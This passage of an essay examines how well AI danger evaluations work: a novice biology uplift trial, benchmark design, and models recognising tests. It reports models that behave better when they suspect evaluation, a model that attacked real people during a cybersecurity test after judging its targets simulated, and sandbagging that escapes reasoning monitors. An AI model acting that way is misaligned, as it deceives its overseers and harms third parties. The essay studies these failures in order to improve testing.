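The forecasts came from biology experts and experienced forecasters. Leading models were already outperforming experts on benchmarks of biological knowledge and experimental troubleshooting, and Hong and colleagues had chosen these models for their high scores. A prediction of novices' results based on those scores would have been far off.

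The trial is less reassuring than the second row suggests. It had nine successes in total, so its chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success was only 36%. Hong and colleagues therefore pooled all five tasks in a statistical model, which estimated that AI multiplied the chance of completing the core sequence by 1.32, with a range from 0.69 to 2.35. The forecasters clearly misjudged how many people would succeed, but the factor of 2.25 they had expected from AI is just inside that range, so the trial can't quite rule it out.

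Participants with AI were also ahead at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked, and they grew cells successfully about six days sooner. A test that counts only finished work would not measure this progress, and a novice with more than eight weeks might have gone on to succeed.

Hong and colleagues suggest two reasons for the gap between question scores and laboratory results. Experts write the benchmark questions in technical language, while a novice may not know what to ask or may not notice a wrong answer, much like the users in the Oxford medical study. Laboratory work also requires skills that are hard to convey in text. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, and 40% of participants with AI never showed it a picture of their work. The models also made mistakes, often recommending the wrong materials for one of the tasks.

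*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) could help separate these reasons because it gives novices the benchmark tasks themselves, on a computer, with or without a model. If a model does well alone but a novice using it does badly on the same question, the loss comes from the conversation. Any further loss in the lab comes from the physical work. But the groups were small, with ten people from outside the sciences and 47 with a scientific background.

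Some comparisons on written questions also give people and models different resources. GPQA's skilled non-experts had unrestricted web access, while testers often run models on the same questions without tools. If the model still scores higher, the result is stronger evidence of its ability than it looks, since search would probably not hurt it and might help. If the model scores lower, a regulator should not be reassured, because web access might close the gap. Neither result shows what a person and a model can do together.

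Hong and colleagues warn against using their trial to estimate the worst case. It tested mid-2025 chatbots with novices who had four hours of training in using them. Current agents can do far more of the planning and checking themselves, and a determined attacker might practise for months. Anthropic's judgement about Mythos 5.1, a year later, is a better guide to the present risk, although Anthropic developed the model.

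### Models that recognise the test

Safety testers also want to know how a model will behave, for instance whether it will cheat or sabotage its user's work. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, ran such a test on Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AISI, 2026) reports that in 96% of cases the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models have also become much better at recognising tests.

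Recognising a test can't give a model an ability it lacks. If it writes a working program during a test, it can write one elsewhere, unless it cheated or had memorised the answer. But a model needs no special skill to refrain from cheating during a test, so one that behaves well whenever it detects signs of a test will pass, however it behaves the rest of the time. Test recognition therefore casts much more doubt on whether a model's good behaviour will carry over to real use than on whether its demonstrated abilities will.

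A model that considers whether it is being tested doesn't necessarily act differently. To measure this more closely, Anthropic examined Mythos 5.2's internal workings during its behaviour audits, as cheema (2026) discusses in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. The model's awareness of the test appeared to shape a concrete choice in 43% of the transcripts, up from between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic hardly estimates how large these effects were, or whether they made behaviour better or worse.

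In a small experiment reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task that tempts them to cheat, with and without an opening line saying the task was part of a benchmark. The line reduced Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative, and it used only one task. If the result holds more widely, a behaviour test that worked on one model may mislead testers about its successor.

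A model can also mistake real targets for simulated ones. In July 2026, during an AISI cybersecurity test, Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* and found that the model often decided, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. They advise testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model believes nothing is real. Good behaviour is weaker evidence when the model suspects a test.

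Adding tools does not solve this problem, since a simulated office with search and email can still look like a test. Monitoring real use helps more. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports that the model's most worrying behaviour emerged only after a 24-hour review, when Anthropic monitored its use inside the company.

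Ability scores can also mislead, because a model could underperform on purpose (sandbagging) and appear less dangerous than it is. METR looked for signs of this in 81 transcripts of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's reasoning and found none. In earlier work, its monitor had caught 79% of artificial examples. The check relies on models writing down their reasoning, which they now need to do less. In AISI's tests, GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong contest student about 40 minutes without writing out its working, compared with six minutes for the best earlier model, as reported in 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). A transcript with no sign of sandbagging is therefore weaker evidence that a model tried its best than it was in 2025.

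### The case for cheap early warnings

Defenders of simple restricted tests can accept most of this and still want to keep them. They can point out that an early warning is useful as long as it comes in time, even if it greatly overstates the danger. A developer can run closed-book questions on every version of a model during training, set a low alarm threshold, and run the expensive tests only on versions that exceed it. A false alarm then leads only to some extra testing.

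Laboratory trials are too slow to guide decisions about the newest models. The trial by Hong and colleagues lasted eight weeks, during which OpenAI and Anthropic both released new models, and its results came out about six months after it ended. The METR staff member's essay argues that such trials are unlikely to replace benchmarks in these decisions because they are slow. Trials can also miss moderate effects when few participants succeed, whereas a benchmark with a few hundred questions can show fairly small differences between models.

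This defence is convincing where the danger depends largely on knowledge. A high closed-book score shows that a model can supply facts a novice lacks, and the laboratory trial suggests that scores on biology questions overstate what a novice can do with those facts, which is the safer error. The defence is much less convincing for hacking and other tasks where models score near zero without tools, because lowering the alarm level doesn't help if the score barely moves while the ability with tools rises. For those dangers, even a quick early-warning test has to include code execution.

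A warning test also stops being useful once every new model reaches its threshold. By early 2026, Opus 4.6 had reached the top of the tests Anthropic had used to show that earlier models could not automate its research. The company instead asked 16 of its researchers whether the model could fully do the job of an entry-level colleague working remotely, and they said no.
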